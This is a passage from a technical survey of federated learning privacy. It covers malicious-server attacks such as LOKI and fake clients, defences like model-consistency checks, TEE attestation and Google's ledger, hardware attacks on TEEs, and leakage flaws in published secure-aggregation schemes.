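In some attacks, the model copies training data into the updates. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds extra layers to the start of the model and gives each client its own place in them. It is as if three clients sent (4, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 100). Secure aggregation adds these entry by entry, so the server can read each client's value from the total, (4, 5, 100).

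In the test, each of 100 clients had 64 images and took several training steps before sending its update. A single round leaked 82.7% of the images from CIFAR-100 (5,290 of 6,400), 81.3% from Tiny ImageNet and 76.7% from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best earlier method leaked less than 1%.

LOKI also works if every client gets the same model. The server then recovers slightly fewer images and can't tell whose they are, but checking that all clients have the same model doesn't detect the attack.

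For 100 clients, the extra layers add about 80 million parameters, or 157 million if every client gets the same model, while the ResNet-50 classifier in the test has only about 25 million. Most of the 80 million are zeros, which compress well, but anyone who compared the model with its published design would notice the extra layers. Zhao and colleagues reply that phones have limited computing power and usually just run the training program they receive.

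### The Gboard study

Suliman, Leith and Halimi, in *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, examined a real system by intercepting the traffic between a Pixel phone and Google's servers in 2023. They found three ways in which Google could get around the protection that federated learning is supposed to provide:

- Gboard sent logs of its training activity together with device identifiers, so Google could tell which phones had taken part.
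- The server could ask a phone to run a program on local data before training and return the result without aggregation.
- The server assigned phones to training groups using requests that identified the device and the user's account, so it could choose a group for a particular person.

The study shows what Google could do, not that it misused any of this, and the software may have changed since.

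It also shows that an ordinary design choice can weaken secure aggregation. In simulations with sentences from Stack Exchange, a model similar to Gboard's leaked many of the words that clients had typed, even when the server saw only the sum of their updates. The leak came from the bias terms in the model's last layer. Without them, the attack became less effective as more clients joined. An operator who includes the bias terms still follows the protocol, because the protocol doesn't specify the model. A proof that assumes a passive server therefore doesn't rule out a model whose design leaks clients' data.

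Suliman and colleagues list five things clients have to trust: that the server follows the protocol, that the model isn't designed to leak, that the key infrastructure is sound, that enough real clients take part, and that the software doesn't bypass aggregation. They ask why anyone who trusts a company this much shouldn't send it the raw data, on condition that it keeps the data in memory only during training and then deletes it. They think the privacy would be about the same, and they call protecting users from an actively malicious service "probably a hopeless endeavour".

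This probably goes too far, because the attacks on secure aggregation require altered models, fake clients or altered software, which someone might notice. With central training, a single intruder could copy everyone's raw data without sending anything unusual to their devices. Still, federated learning adds little protection if nobody outside the company can inspect the models, clients and software.

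### Checking that everyone has the same model

Pasquini and colleagues suggest two ways to stop a server from sending different models to different clients. Clients could sign a short fingerprint of the model they received and exchange it through the server. This usually takes an extra round of messages. Or each pair of clients could derive its mask from their shared secret and the model, so that the masks cancel only if both clients have the same model.

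Suppose the server targets client 1 again. Client 1 uses the masks 7 and 20 and sends 4 + 7 + 20 = 31. Clients 2 and 3 have a different model, so they derive different masks with client 1, for example 12 and 41. They still share the mask −3. Client 2 sends 0 − 12 − 3 = −15, and client 3 sends 0 − 41 + 3 = −38. The total is −22, from which the server learns nothing about the 4. Deriving the masks from the model requires no extra messages.

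Both methods need a key registry that the server doesn't control. They also don't suit asynchronous training, where clients work on different versions of the model by design. Pasquini and colleagues describe that case as an open problem.

Sultan, Bo and colleagues (2025), in *RLSA-PFL*, use intermediate servers to check that every client receives the same model. The main server sends them an authentication code for the model, which they pass on to every client. A client stops taking part if its model doesn't match the code or if different intermediate servers send different codes. This works if at least one intermediate server and two clients are honest, but it also needs a key registry. Sultan and colleagues say that Flamingo, an earlier secure aggregation protocol, can also detect the attack.

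### Checking who takes part

None of these checks stops fake clients, which can all receive the genuine model and confirm that they did. Minimum group sizes, such as the one in ELSA, don't help either if fake clients count towards the minimum.

Pasquini and colleagues think a trusted key registry is enough to rule out simple fake-client attacks. Boenisch and colleagues disagree, because a server can register its fake clients before training starts. A registry can show that a key belongs to a registered client, but not that the client is independent of the server.

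Random client selection makes it harder for a server to group many fake clients with one target. In *Lotto* (2024), clients select themselves. Each uses its private key to compute a random number from public information, takes part only if the number falls in a set range, and gives the others a proof they can check. In *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022), the server selects the clients but must prove that the choice was random.

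How well random selection works depends on the share of registered clients that are fake. If 20% are fake, a round of 50 contains about 40 honest clients, and in the test by Boenisch and colleagues the server could then isolate none of the target's examples. If 90% are fake, the round contains only about five honest clients, and the server could isolate 63% of the target's examples. Random selection therefore needs a registry that makes fake clients difficult or expensive to create, such as one that admits only licensed hospitals. Such a registry is much easier to run for a few dozen organisations than for millions of phones.

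Secure hardware on the server doesn't remove the problem. Kairouz and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that even if a hardware-protected program shuffles clients' messages, an honest client is still exposed when all the others are fake. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) adds randomly chosen clients as auditors, which lets designers estimate the risk of a fake-client attack but not rule it out. For example, suppose such an attack succeeds if more than half of 20 auditors are fake. If 10% of all clients are fake, the attack has less than a one-in-a-million chance of success, but if 40% are fake, the chance is about 13%.

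### Inspecting the model

Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, are the most optimistic about the risk from altered models. They argue that in realistic training an attack can't both recover a lot of data and go undetected. They point out that PyTorch and TensorFlow, the standard machine-learning libraries, refuse or ignore parameters for layers that a client's copy of the model doesn't have, so attacks that add layers often fail even if nobody is looking for them.

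This works only if the client gets its copy of the design from somewhere other than the server. In many systems, the server sends the training program along with the model, so it can supply a program that includes the extra layers.

SEER, an attack that keeps the original design, is harder to detect. The attacker trains the model's weights together with a secret decoder, which can recover an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li argue that SEER depends on batch normalisation, which many newer models don't use, and on clients taking only one training step per round. But the two-parameter attack by Pasquini and colleagues, which is also hidden, doesn't need batch normalisation, and they adapted it to clients that take several steps.

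Wang and Li propose that clients check the model's parameters for suspicious patterns before training. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, criticise this check because it covers only a fixed set of layers. They instead have clients look for improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the error and gradients. They report that clients can then detect four recent attacks, including SEER, without changing the training protocol.

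The method requires each client to know the model's design and keep its own model from the last round it joined. A hospital that trains in every round can easily do this. A phone in a large system may take part only once, so it would have no earlier model. The phone would also need software that reports problems honestly, but the company that runs the server often writes that software.

Inspecting the model for altered weights does little against fake clients. Altered weights make the target's data easier to recover, but a server that has isolated the target's update can attack it without them. The attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi works this way when clients take a single training step.

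| Defence | Different models | Fake clients | One leaky model for everyone | Whom or what clients must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed fingerprints or model-dependent masks | Stops them | No effect | No effect | A key registry |
| Codes sent through intermediate servers | Detects them | No effect | No effect | A key registry and one intermediate server |
| Minimum group size | No effect | Little effect if fakes count | No effect | Whoever counts the clients |
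| Verifiable random selection | No effect | Works if few clients are fake | No effect | A registry that limits fakes |
| Inspection by clients | Detects some | No effect | Detects some | The client software and a known model design |

A system would need several of these defences, and most rely on someone other than the server's operator to run a registry, publish the model's design or check the software.

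### A server that turns malicious later

If a server is malicious from the start, a proof that assumes a passive server guarantees nothing. The operator can design a leaky model, register fake clients and write the client software before anyone joins. Clients also have no model from an honest round to compare with later models.

If the server was passive until someone took it over, the proof still covers the earlier rounds. With secure aggregation, a thief who copies the old records therefore gets only masked updates and totals. Gilbert mentions the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, which exposed the personal information of 147 million people. Equifax wasn't using federated learning, but a passive-server protocol can prevent this kind of theft.

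Two-server designs are more vulnerable to this kind of theft. Anyone who obtains both servers' old records can combine the shares and recover every update, even if the operators never colluded. The operators can prevent this by deleting the shares after each round, but clients have to trust them to do so.

The proof doesn't protect later rounds. An intruder who controls the live server needs only one round to isolate a client's update by sending clients different models. This would suit someone interested in a few individuals, like the hackers who broke into Google in 2009 and, as Gilbert notes, targeted activists' email accounts. Fake clients would take longer to set up unless the operator already had some. Regular participants have a better chance of detecting the change because they can compare the new model with one from before the takeover.

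A legal order for old records reveals no more than a theft of them would. But if an order requires the operator to send one user a different model, the server becomes malicious towards that user, even though the company did not want to attack anyone. The commercial incentives that make a passive server plausible offer no protection in that case.

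## The view that a server's honesty should be attested by hardware

Clients can't see which program a server runs, so a passive server can turn malicious without warning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner et al., 2024) lists the difficulty of checking what a server does among the main unsolved problems of federated learning. Supporters of hardware attestation want the server's processor to prove which program will receive a client's data before the client sends any.

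### How a processor proves which program it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it runs. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, so even an administrator with root access shouldn't be able to read or change what is inside. The proof is called remote attestation, and it has five steps:

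1. When the TEE starts, the processor computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the first software it loads. Each layer of software then does the same for the next, up to the application.
2. The application creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
3. A chain of signatures ties the hashes and the public key to a signing key in the processor, which the chip's maker has certified.
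4. The client checks the signatures and compares the hashes with those of the programs it accepts.
5. If they match, the client encrypts its data with the public key, so that only the attested program can decrypt it.

If the operator changes one line of the program, the hash changes and clients refuse to send anything. But attestation shows only which program is running, and that program could be designed to leak data. Somebody has to read the source code to check that it doesn't leak data, and compile it to confirm that it produces the same hash.

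### Google's ledger

*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Google built on this idea. Clients verify the attestation of only one program, the ledger, which runs in a TEE and controls the decryption keys.

Suppose client 3 is about to send its 100. Its phone downloads the ledger's attestation and an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, their settings and how often each may run. One example policy allows one program to select records and another to add them up with noise, at an epsilon of at most 1. Each may use the data once. The phone encrypts the 100 with a one-off key, encrypts that key for the ledger, and binds the policy to the result. The server stores the encrypted data but can't decrypt it.

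Later, a processing program in another TEE requests the key from the ledger. The ledger checks the program's attestation against the policy, records the use and releases the key only if the policy allows it. The software that schedules these steps handles only encrypted data, so clients don't have to trust it.

Phones also check that the policy and the ledger's software appear in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards, so an operator can't give one user a special policy without publishing it. A non-profit independent of Google runs the log. The attested program adds the noise, so the guarantee for client 3 holds even if every other client is fake.

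Without the limit on uses, an operator could repeat a noisy sum many times and average the noise away. The ledger keeps its usage records in the same memory as its keys, so wiping the records to get another run would also destroy the keys. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google already uses a version of the system for statistics and spreads the ledger's work over several TEEs in case one crashes.

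Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, extend this approach to training Gboard's models. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and TEEs on Google's servers do the training. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones per group, it did as well as the existing model on the main measures of typing.

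A system in which raw data leaves the phone wouldn't count as federated learning under the definition that Google researchers helped to write in 2019. Their newer definition requires clients to control who can process their data, wherever it is.

### A robust rule on visible updates

A TEE could remove the conflict between hiding updates and inspecting them. The program would read the updates 4, 5 and 100, take the median and release only the 5, with noise if the policy requires it. It could use ordinary arithmetic, so the Multi-Krum multiplications that took two passive servers four hours would take one processor core a few seconds.

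Google doesn't appear to use its system this way. Daly and colleagues describe differentially private training, which limits how much any one client can influence the model, but no robust aggregation rule. Meta's Papaya system also uses TEEs, but according to Eichner and colleagues, clients send the TEE encrypted random seeds for their masks. A TEE that receives only seeds can remove the combined mask from a total but can't compare updates. Some research prototypes do use TEEs to detect poisoning. In CrowdGuard, which *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) mentions, clients test one another's models inside TEEs and vote on which are poisoned.

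Even without a robust rule, Google's new design prevents a malicious client from writing a harmful update directly, because the attested program computes every update from the uploaded data. The client can still try to poison the model by uploading crafted data, such as thousands of invented sentences that all suggest the same next word.

Any robust rule in this system would probably have to be public. Operators can keep code secret only if it handles one client's data at a time. Secret code with access to several clients' data could copy one client's data into every output, and the noise would then be too small to hide it. A rule that compares clients needs access to several clients' data, so it can't be secret, and attackers could read it and design their data to pass.

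### Auditors chosen from the clients

A TEE loses its memory when it crashes. If it saves an encrypted copy of that memory to disk, the server can reload an old copy (a rollback) or run two copies side by side (a fork). Rollbacks and forks are particularly dangerous for DP-FTRL, the family of training methods that Gboard uses, because these methods correlate the noise between rounds to reduce the total noise.

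Suppose the noise for a round is 12. The server runs the round with client 1's update of 4 and fake clients that send zeros, and gets 16. It then reloads the copy saved before the round, runs the round again with only fake clients, and gets 12. The difference, 4, is client 1's update. Refusing to save copies doesn't solve the problem, because a server can pretend to have crashed and secretly continue with fake clients.

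In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa remove the passive-server assumption from DP-FTRL by having clients check that training has only one history. Each round adds an entry to a chain of attested records, and the TEE picks random clients to audit the next round. The auditors check the attestation and refuse to sign if they have already approved a round that continues from the same record. The TEE reveals the noisy total only after collecting enough signatures. A reloaded copy would need auditors to approve the same step twice, and the honest ones would refuse.

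The signature threshold must allow for both dishonest and absent auditors. With 129 auditors and a threshold of 86, a fork needs 172 signatures. Only dishonest auditors would sign twice, so at least 43 must be dishonest. If 10% of all clients are dishonest, the chance of having that many dishonest auditors in any of 10,000 rounds is about one in 200 million. The threshold also allows 43 auditors to drop out. Takagi and Hasegawa also give 129 as the number of auditors needed when 10% of clients are dishonest and 10% of those available drop out.

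An audit adds little traffic, since the auditor receives about 5 kilobytes and returns 64 bytes. With ten million clients and 10,000 rounds, only about one client in eight would ever have to perform one. The code that tracks the history is about 700 lines long, excluding libraries, compared with 1,100 and 2,300 for two earlier systems that prevent rollbacks by copying the state across several TEEs. These figures don't show how fast a full training run would be.

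The number of clients online matters more. The server nominates candidates from the clients online, and dishonest clients can always be online. If half of all clients are online, dishonest clients who make up 10% of the total can make up 20% of the candidates. If only a tenth are online, which is plausible for phones that must be idle and charging, dishonest clients could fill every place. The design also needs a registry that limits fake clients.

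The design doesn't address poisoning. Honest clients clip their own updates to the permitted norm, but the formal model lets dishonest clients submit any value. The aggregation method decrypts only the total of the updates, so the TEE would need a different method to apply a robust aggregation rule.

### Proof of correctness without secrecy

VerifiableFL uses hardware to prove that everyone followed the protocol, but does not rely on the hardware to keep data secret. Guo and colleagues introduce "exclaves", isolated areas whose contents the operator can read but not change. A separate security processor holds the only secret, the key that signs attestations.

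Each exclave performs one task, such as training on a client's data or combining the updates. It then issues a signed record with hashes of the program, the inputs and the outputs. If client 1 sends 4 and the server's exclave receives 40, the hashes don't match. An auditor links the records into a graph of the whole training run. Altered data, skipped steps and missing clients show up in the graph as breaks or unexpected shapes.

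This works with any robust aggregation rule, because the server has access to the updates and the record shows that it ran the right program. Of the three guarantees, VerifiableFL makes output correctness checkable but doesn't provide input privacy. When one of its servers is malicious, ELSA keeps inputs private but doesn't make output correctness checkable. Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation for privacy, but the exclave would then receive only the total and could no longer compare updates. In their tests, clients added noise to their updates before sending them.

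In tests with four clients and six models of up to 124 million parameters, training was 5–11% slower than with no protection. Running the same software in ordinary TEEs slowed it by 1–7%. For 100 clients and 1,000 rounds, an auditor needed 19 seconds to check the signatures and build the graph. True exclaves need firmware changes that only the chipmaker can make, so the researchers emulated them on AMD processors, with slightly weaker security. Clients need this hardware too, which makes the system more suitable for hospitals and banks than for phones.

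A record proves that a program ran at least once with certain inputs, but not that it ran only once. A client could therefore repeat a randomised training step and submit the result it prefers.

### Catching a cheat with a known probability

VerifiableFL detects cheating but doesn't prevent it. Covert security, which Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced in 2007, is a formal model of this kind of protection. It lies between the passive and malicious models. A covert adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, but honest participants catch it with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor.

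A common way to achieve this is for a server to prepare ten copies of a step and let another participant open nine at random. If the nine are correct, they use the tenth. A server that tampers with one copy escapes detection only if that copy stays closed, so the deterrence factor is 90%. Halving the chance of escape requires twice as many copies.

Whether this deters anyone depends on the penalty. To make cheating not worthwhile, the penalty must exceed the gain at a deterrence factor of 50%, and must be more than nine times the gain at 10%. Penalties do little to deter an anonymous intruder. In the weaker versions of the model, a party caught cheating still keeps what it learned.

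VerifiableFL has no fixed deterrence factor. Its graph should expose any deviation it covers, so the chance of detection depends mainly on whether someone checks it. Client auditing is closer to full protection against a malicious server, because the auditors must approve a round before the server receives any result. It doesn't rely on a penalty, and its protocol has no step for reporting a server that tries to cheat.

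Client auditing depends on the server getting only one draw of auditors per round. If a crash led to a new draw, the server could keep crashing the TEE until it got enough dishonest auditors. Takagi and Hasegawa therefore have the TEE encrypt its choice of the next auditors before the current ones sign, and use the same choice after a crash. If the key leaks, the server can see each choice in advance and force crashes until one includes enough dishonest auditors. They also describe a recovery method that needs no secret key, but it is more complicated and needs two consecutive groups of auditors to stay available.

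### Reading the memory of an honest program

According to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, outsiders could discover any tampering with the system, as long as the TEEs work correctly. But an operator who can read a TEE's memory can copy the data without tampering with the program. The attestation stays valid and the public log looks normal, so audits can't detect the copying, as with a passive server.

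Some attacks rely on side channels, such as how long a program runs or which parts of memory it uses. Cheu and colleagues say that their system doesn't yet protect against these attacks. A robust aggregation rule could make them worse, because sorting or discarding updates may use memory in an order that depends on their values, whereas adding them up does not. That order could reveal which client the rule rejected. Programmers can prevent this by making memory use independent of the data, but the program then runs more slowly.

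Other attacks need physical access, and Eichner and colleagues excluded them from their threat model because they require great sophistication and have no known mitigation. Attacks published in autumn 2025 undermine the first reason. Battering RAM, from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven, broke the protections of both Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with a circuit board costing about $50, placed between the processor and its memory. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, extracted an SGX machine's attestation key. Both worked on older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, by researchers mostly from the same two universities, extended the approach to DDR5 servers with equipment costing less than $1,000. It obtained attestation keys from Intel machines and secrets from programs protected by SEV-SNP.

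These attacks work because the processors always encrypt the same value at the same address to the same pattern. Someone who watches the wires and learns what a pattern stands for can recognise it when it returns. With a stolen attestation key, an operator can sign a report claiming that a spying program is the approved one. On AMD machines, a separate security processor holds the attestation key, but the ledger's decryption keys are in ordinary TEE memory and would be enough to open clients' uploads. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks.

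Exclaves are less vulnerable to an attacker who only reads memory, since they hold no secrets. But Battering RAM could also change memory contents, which would defeat exclaves.

Google has started to add cryptography inside the TEE for this reason. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system for Android's SafetyCore service in which no server memory holds an individual value, even inside a TEE. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the total, so the values stay hidden even if the hardware fails. But a TEE that receives only the total can't run a robust rule, so this protection brings back the conflict between privacy and poisoning defences that the hardware was supposed to remove.

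### Who can check an attestation

Even with server attestation, most users still have to trust the client software, because an app on their phone checks the attestation for them. Google publishes the source code for the check, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that it often has to go into proprietary apps that outsiders can't rebuild and compare with the published code. An app could skip the check, or send the data elsewhere before running it.

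Outside experts can now monitor the public log without owning a participating phone, and Daly and colleagues put the full Python training program in the policy. But the log doesn't ensure that anyone inspects the code, which can include a whole Linux system. Phones could require an independent auditor's signature as well as Google's, but the production system Eichner and colleagues describe didn't use this option. Takagi and Hasegawa suggest phones could leave the complex check of an Intel attestation to Intel's own verification service, which would make users even more dependent on the chip's maker.

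### Compared with two non-colluding servers

Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip's maker doesn't collude with the operator. The maker is therefore rather like a second server operator that has no obvious use for the clients' data. It takes part in every deployment without having to run anything.

With two servers, each run by a different operator, an operator who inspects its own machine finds only random-looking shares. With a TEE, one operator has all the data in its own building, and privacy depends on the chip preventing that operator from reading it.

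| Design | What an attacker needs to read updates | What an attacker needs to falsify the result |
|---|---|---|
| Two passive servers | Both servers' records, or control of one server in some designs | Control of either server |
| ELSA | Both servers' records | Control of either server |
| One server with a TEE | A way to read the TEE's memory, or the chip maker's help | A way to change the program or forge attestations |
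| VerifiableFL alone | Access to the server | A way to alter an exclave or forge its records, or an auditor who doesn't check |

Eichner and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by running each server of a two-server protocol in its own TEE, with chips from different makers in different data centres. Attestation would provide evidence that both servers follow the protocol, so designers could use the faster protocols for passive servers, including protocols that run Krum on hidden updates. An attacker who could read the memory of one TEE would get only that server's shares. But if the attacker could also change the program, that server would become malicious, and a protocol designed for passive servers might no longer protect anyone's update.

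## How much a passive server still learns

Even if attestation guarantees that every server follows its protocol, the servers can still learn about clients from the aggregate. Many poisoning defences also reveal other values, such as the distances between updates, and some published protocols contain mistakes that let a passive server read the updates they are meant to hide.

### Comparing totals from different rounds

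Secure aggregation hides each update within a round, but the server sees the totals from many rounds with different clients. Suppose clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, clients 1 and 3 in the next, and clients 2 and 3 in a third. If clients 1, 2 and 3 send 4, 5 and 100 every time, the totals are 9, 104 and 105. The server adds 9 and 104, subtracts 105 and gets 8, which is twice client 1's update.

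Real updates change from round to round, so this method only estimates each client's average update, and the errors build up over millions of parameters. Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, get better results by estimating much less. Their server tries to infer one fact about each client, such as whether it trained on a particular image. The server uses similar data of its own to train a detector that computes a weighted sum of an update's entries. With the weights 2 and 1, for example, the update (3, 4) scores 10.

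Adding up the clients' scores gives the same result as scoring the total of their updates. The server can therefore score each round's total and solve for one number per client instead of millions. It needs only the totals, the shared models and a list of who took part. It can do this from stored records after training, so nobody can detect it. A client that knows who took part can do the same, because it can see the totals as changes in the shared model.

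In the main tests, 10 of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 had the target image. Kerkouche and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged clients that have the image with the share of clients with the image that the server flags. Flagging every client would score 18%. Their method peaked at 79% in one membership test and 86% in another, and the lowest score they report for any test is 69%.

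These conditions favoured the server. Some clients had only 25 images, so a single image had a large effect on the update. The attack became less accurate as the datasets grew. The server's own data also came from the same collection as the clients'. Having more clients also makes the attack harder. When the task was to find clients that deliberately trained to increase the error, the older method of estimating whole updates scored 100% with 50 clients, 69% with 100 and 21% with 200. The newer method's score fell less.

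The same leak can help catch poisoners. On two of the three image sets, the newer method found clients that reversed their updates or trained to increase the error, reaching a success rate of about 80% within 80 to 100 rounds. But the attackers could damage the model during those rounds, and Kerkouche and colleagues note that a client could evade detection by poisoning only occasionally.

The attack is best suited to systems with dozens or hundreds of clients that take turns. The server needs at least as many rounds as there are clients, and the newer method needs roughly twice as many, so a system with a million phones and 10,000 rounds has far too few rounds. If ten hospitals all take part in every round, the server can't separate their contributions because every total combines the same ten clients.

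A poisoning defence can make the ten hospitals vulnerable again. If Multi-Krum rejects different hospitals in different rounds, the totals cover different groups even though all ten take part, and in BREA the server knows which hospitals were rejected.

### When the aggregate is a single update

Krum leaks more directly, because its output is one client's complete update. Given the updates 4, 5, 6, 7 and 100, it outputs either 5 or 6. A protocol can therefore run Krum correctly and still give the server an update to invert. This doesn't break input privacy as cryptographers define it, because the definition permits whatever the agreed output reveals. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* nevertheless used Krum in its experiment with two passive servers.

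Multi-Krum avoids outputting a single client's update by averaging several. Egger and Bitar (2025), in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, say that BREA and its more efficient successor, ByzSecAgg, use Multi-Krum for this reason, although it has no proven guarantee of robustness. Their own protocol first replaces each update with the sum of that update and its nearest neighbours. With ten clients and at most two attackers, each sum combines eight updates, so Krum never outputs a single client's update. This step also makes robust rules work better when clients have very different data.

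### What distances reveal

In the two-server protocol of He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, the screening server learns the distance between every pair of updates. Their paper, *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, calls this leak "marginal for high-dimensional neural networks" and proves that the screening server learns nothing else about the updates. The argument is that very different pairs of updates can be the same distance apart. Two updates with 100 entries are 10 apart if every entry differs by 1, or if only one entry differs, by 10.

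This is mostly right if no client colludes with the server. The distances determine the shape the updates form, but not its position or orientation. The server might learn from a small distance between two updates that two hospitals treat similar patients, but it would not learn the value of any parameter.

Colluding clients change this because the server then knows some of the points. Let $a_0, \dots, a_k$ be the updates of $k+1$ colluding clients and $x$ the victim's update. The server knows each squared distance $d_i = \|x - a_i\|^2$. Expanding the squares and subtracting $d_i$ from $d_0$ removes the unknown $\|x\|^2$ and leaves

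$$x \cdot (a_i - a_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_0 - d_i + \|a_i\|^2 - \|a_0\|^2\right).$$

The server and its partners know everything on the right, so they have $k$ linear equations for $x$. The equations are independent if the colluding updates are affinely independent, meaning that the $k$ differences $a_i - a_0$ are linearly independent. Together they then determine the projection of $x$ onto the $k$-dimensional subspace through the colluding updates. Pythagoras' theorem gives the distance from $x$ to that subspace, but not the direction. The server and its partners can't learn more from the victim's distances $d_i$ to the colluders, because every update with the same projection and the same distance to the subspace would produce the same values.

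Suppose the victim's update is (3, 4) and three colluding clients send (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances from the victim's update to these three are 25, 20 and 18. The victim's first entry is (25 − 20 + 1) / 2 = 3 and its second is (25 − 18 + 1) / 2 = 4.

For a small model, this can break privacy completely. A regression with ten inputs and an intercept has 11 parameters, so 12 colluding clients can recover the full update of every other client. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* allows just under half of the clients to be malicious, such as 12 out of 25.

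For ResNet-18, the same calculation looks reassuring. BREA can be set up to withstand 33 colluding clients out of 100, who would fix 32 dimensions out of 11 million. If those directions were random, they would contain on average about 0.0003% of the victim's squared update length.

But colluding clients can choose the directions. If one sends zeros and another sends the weights of the detector from Kerkouche and colleagues, the formula gives the detector's exact score for every honest client. With the weights (2, 1) and the victim's update (3, 4), the squared distances are 25 and 10, and the score is (25 − 10 + 5) / 2 = 10, as before. The server already has the distances before the robust rule is applied, though the rule may then reject both colluding updates.

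With two colluding clients, the attack doesn't have to compare totals from different rounds, so it doesn't need many rounds or changing groups, and the number of parameters makes no difference. Early in training, the detector in the tests by Kerkouche and colleagues distinguished well between updates with and without the target image. The combined attack follows from the algebra, but none of these papers tested it. If clients and servers do collude, the attack makes "marginal" a poor description of the leak.

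BREA reveals slightly more than the distances. In the earlier example, three people sent the server 0, 1 and 4, which lie on a curve whose value at zero is the squared distance, 1. The server can reconstruct the whole curve, and the curve's other values depend on the random numbers that hide the updates. Xia, Hofmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, point out this extra leak and say that ByzSecAgg removes it.

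The clients can do this by adding a random curve that equals zero at $x = 0$ and is unknown to the server. If they add $3x + 5x^2$, the three answers become 8, 27 and 58. The server still gets 3 × 8 − 3 × 27 + 58 = 1, but the rest of the curve is now random.

### Schemes that reuse their masks

In some schemes, a passive server can recover updates without help from a client. PEFL, a two-server scheme from 2021, is the clearest case. One server collects the encrypted updates, and the other holds the decryption key. The first server masks the updates before passing them on, so that the second can help with the calculations without seeing the real values.

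Schneider, Suresh and Yalame (2024), in *Comments on "Privacy-Enhanced Federated Learning Against Poisoning Adversaries"*, show that this masking fails. To measure how well a client's update correlates with the median, PEFL multiplies every entry of the update by the same secret number. To prepare the update for aggregation, it adds another secret number to every entry. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the numbers are 5 and 10:

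| Step | What the second server decrypts | Difference between the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 15, 20 | 5 |
| Aggregation | 13, 14 | 1 |

Adding the same number to both entries doesn't change the difference between them, so the true difference is 1. Multiplication turned that difference into 5, so the multiplier must be 5. Dividing 15 and 20 by 5 gives the original entries, 3 and 4. The server can do this for every client whose entries aren't all equal, without colluding with anyone or departing from the protocol.

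Using a different mask for each entry would distort the correlation. Similarly, PEFL adds the same number to all clients' values to find the median of each parameter, because different numbers would change their order. That step alone reveals the exact differences between clients, as the shared mask does in the scheme by Nie and colleagues. Schneider and colleagues add that the second server could enrol as an ordinary client, submit a known update and subtract it to find the masks. They consider this compatible with passive behaviour, which is debatable, but the attack in the table doesn't depend on it.

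They first published the flaw in PEFL in January 2023. By September 2024, PEFL had 206 citations. They list four later papers that repeated its errors or adopted its methods. Three are surveys, which readers often use to find methods that work.

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks*, found a similar mistake in ShieldFL. The first server adds the same random vector to a client's update and to the previous round's aggregate, and the second server decrypts both to compare them. Suppose client 3's update is 100, the previous aggregate is 6 and the random number is 30. The second server sees 130 and 36 and learns that the update exceeds the aggregate by 94. Every client knows the aggregate, so any client could tell the second server that it is 6, and the server could then work out that the update is 100. Wu and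 colleagues also say that the second server can combine leaks from two stages of the defence to recover complete updates.

They mark all five earlier two-server schemes in their comparison, including PEFL, LSFL and ShieldFL, as failing to protect privacy, but they demonstrate an attack only on ShieldFL. They say these three schemes fail because many updates are compared with the same baseline.

They also argue that ShieldFL can't use separate random numbers because the comparison would then be wrong, but this seems mistaken. Suppose the servers want to multiply 3 by 4, and the first server adds 10 to the 3 and 20 to the 4. The second server multiplies 13 by 24 and returns 312 in encrypted form. The first server knows both random numbers and holds the original values in encrypted form, so it can subtract 20 × 3, 10 × 4 and 10 × 20, which leaves 12. ShieldFL already has to remove similar terms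 when the two random numbers are equal. Using a fresh random number for each value should therefore fix this leak, as it does in protocols based on Beaver triples.

Wu and colleagues instead use encryption that allows multiplication and mask the products. Their first server still learns how similar each update is to the previous aggregate and to the update that looks most suspicious.

More seriously, the key set-up lets the first server decrypt every client's updates by colluding with a single client. The decryption key is split between the two servers, but it is also split between the first server and each client so that clients can decrypt the new model. If the key is 50, the first server might hold 20 and client 1 the other 30. Together they have the whole key, and the first server already stores everyone's encrypted updates. ShieldFL distributes its keys in the same way. The new scheme's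 formal proof covers two passive servers that don't collude, but not a server that colludes with a client.

### Revealing only the aggregate

In ByITFL, a scheme by Xia and colleagues, a passive server and up to $t$ colluding clients learn nothing more about the other clients' updates than they can infer from the aggregate and their own data. This guarantee is information-theoretic, so it holds however much computing power they have. Even if the server keeps every message, nobody can decrypt the old records later with better computers or mathematics. BREA and ByzSecAgg don't have this property, because their clients publish commitments to their updates, and a powerful enough attacker could open those commitments.

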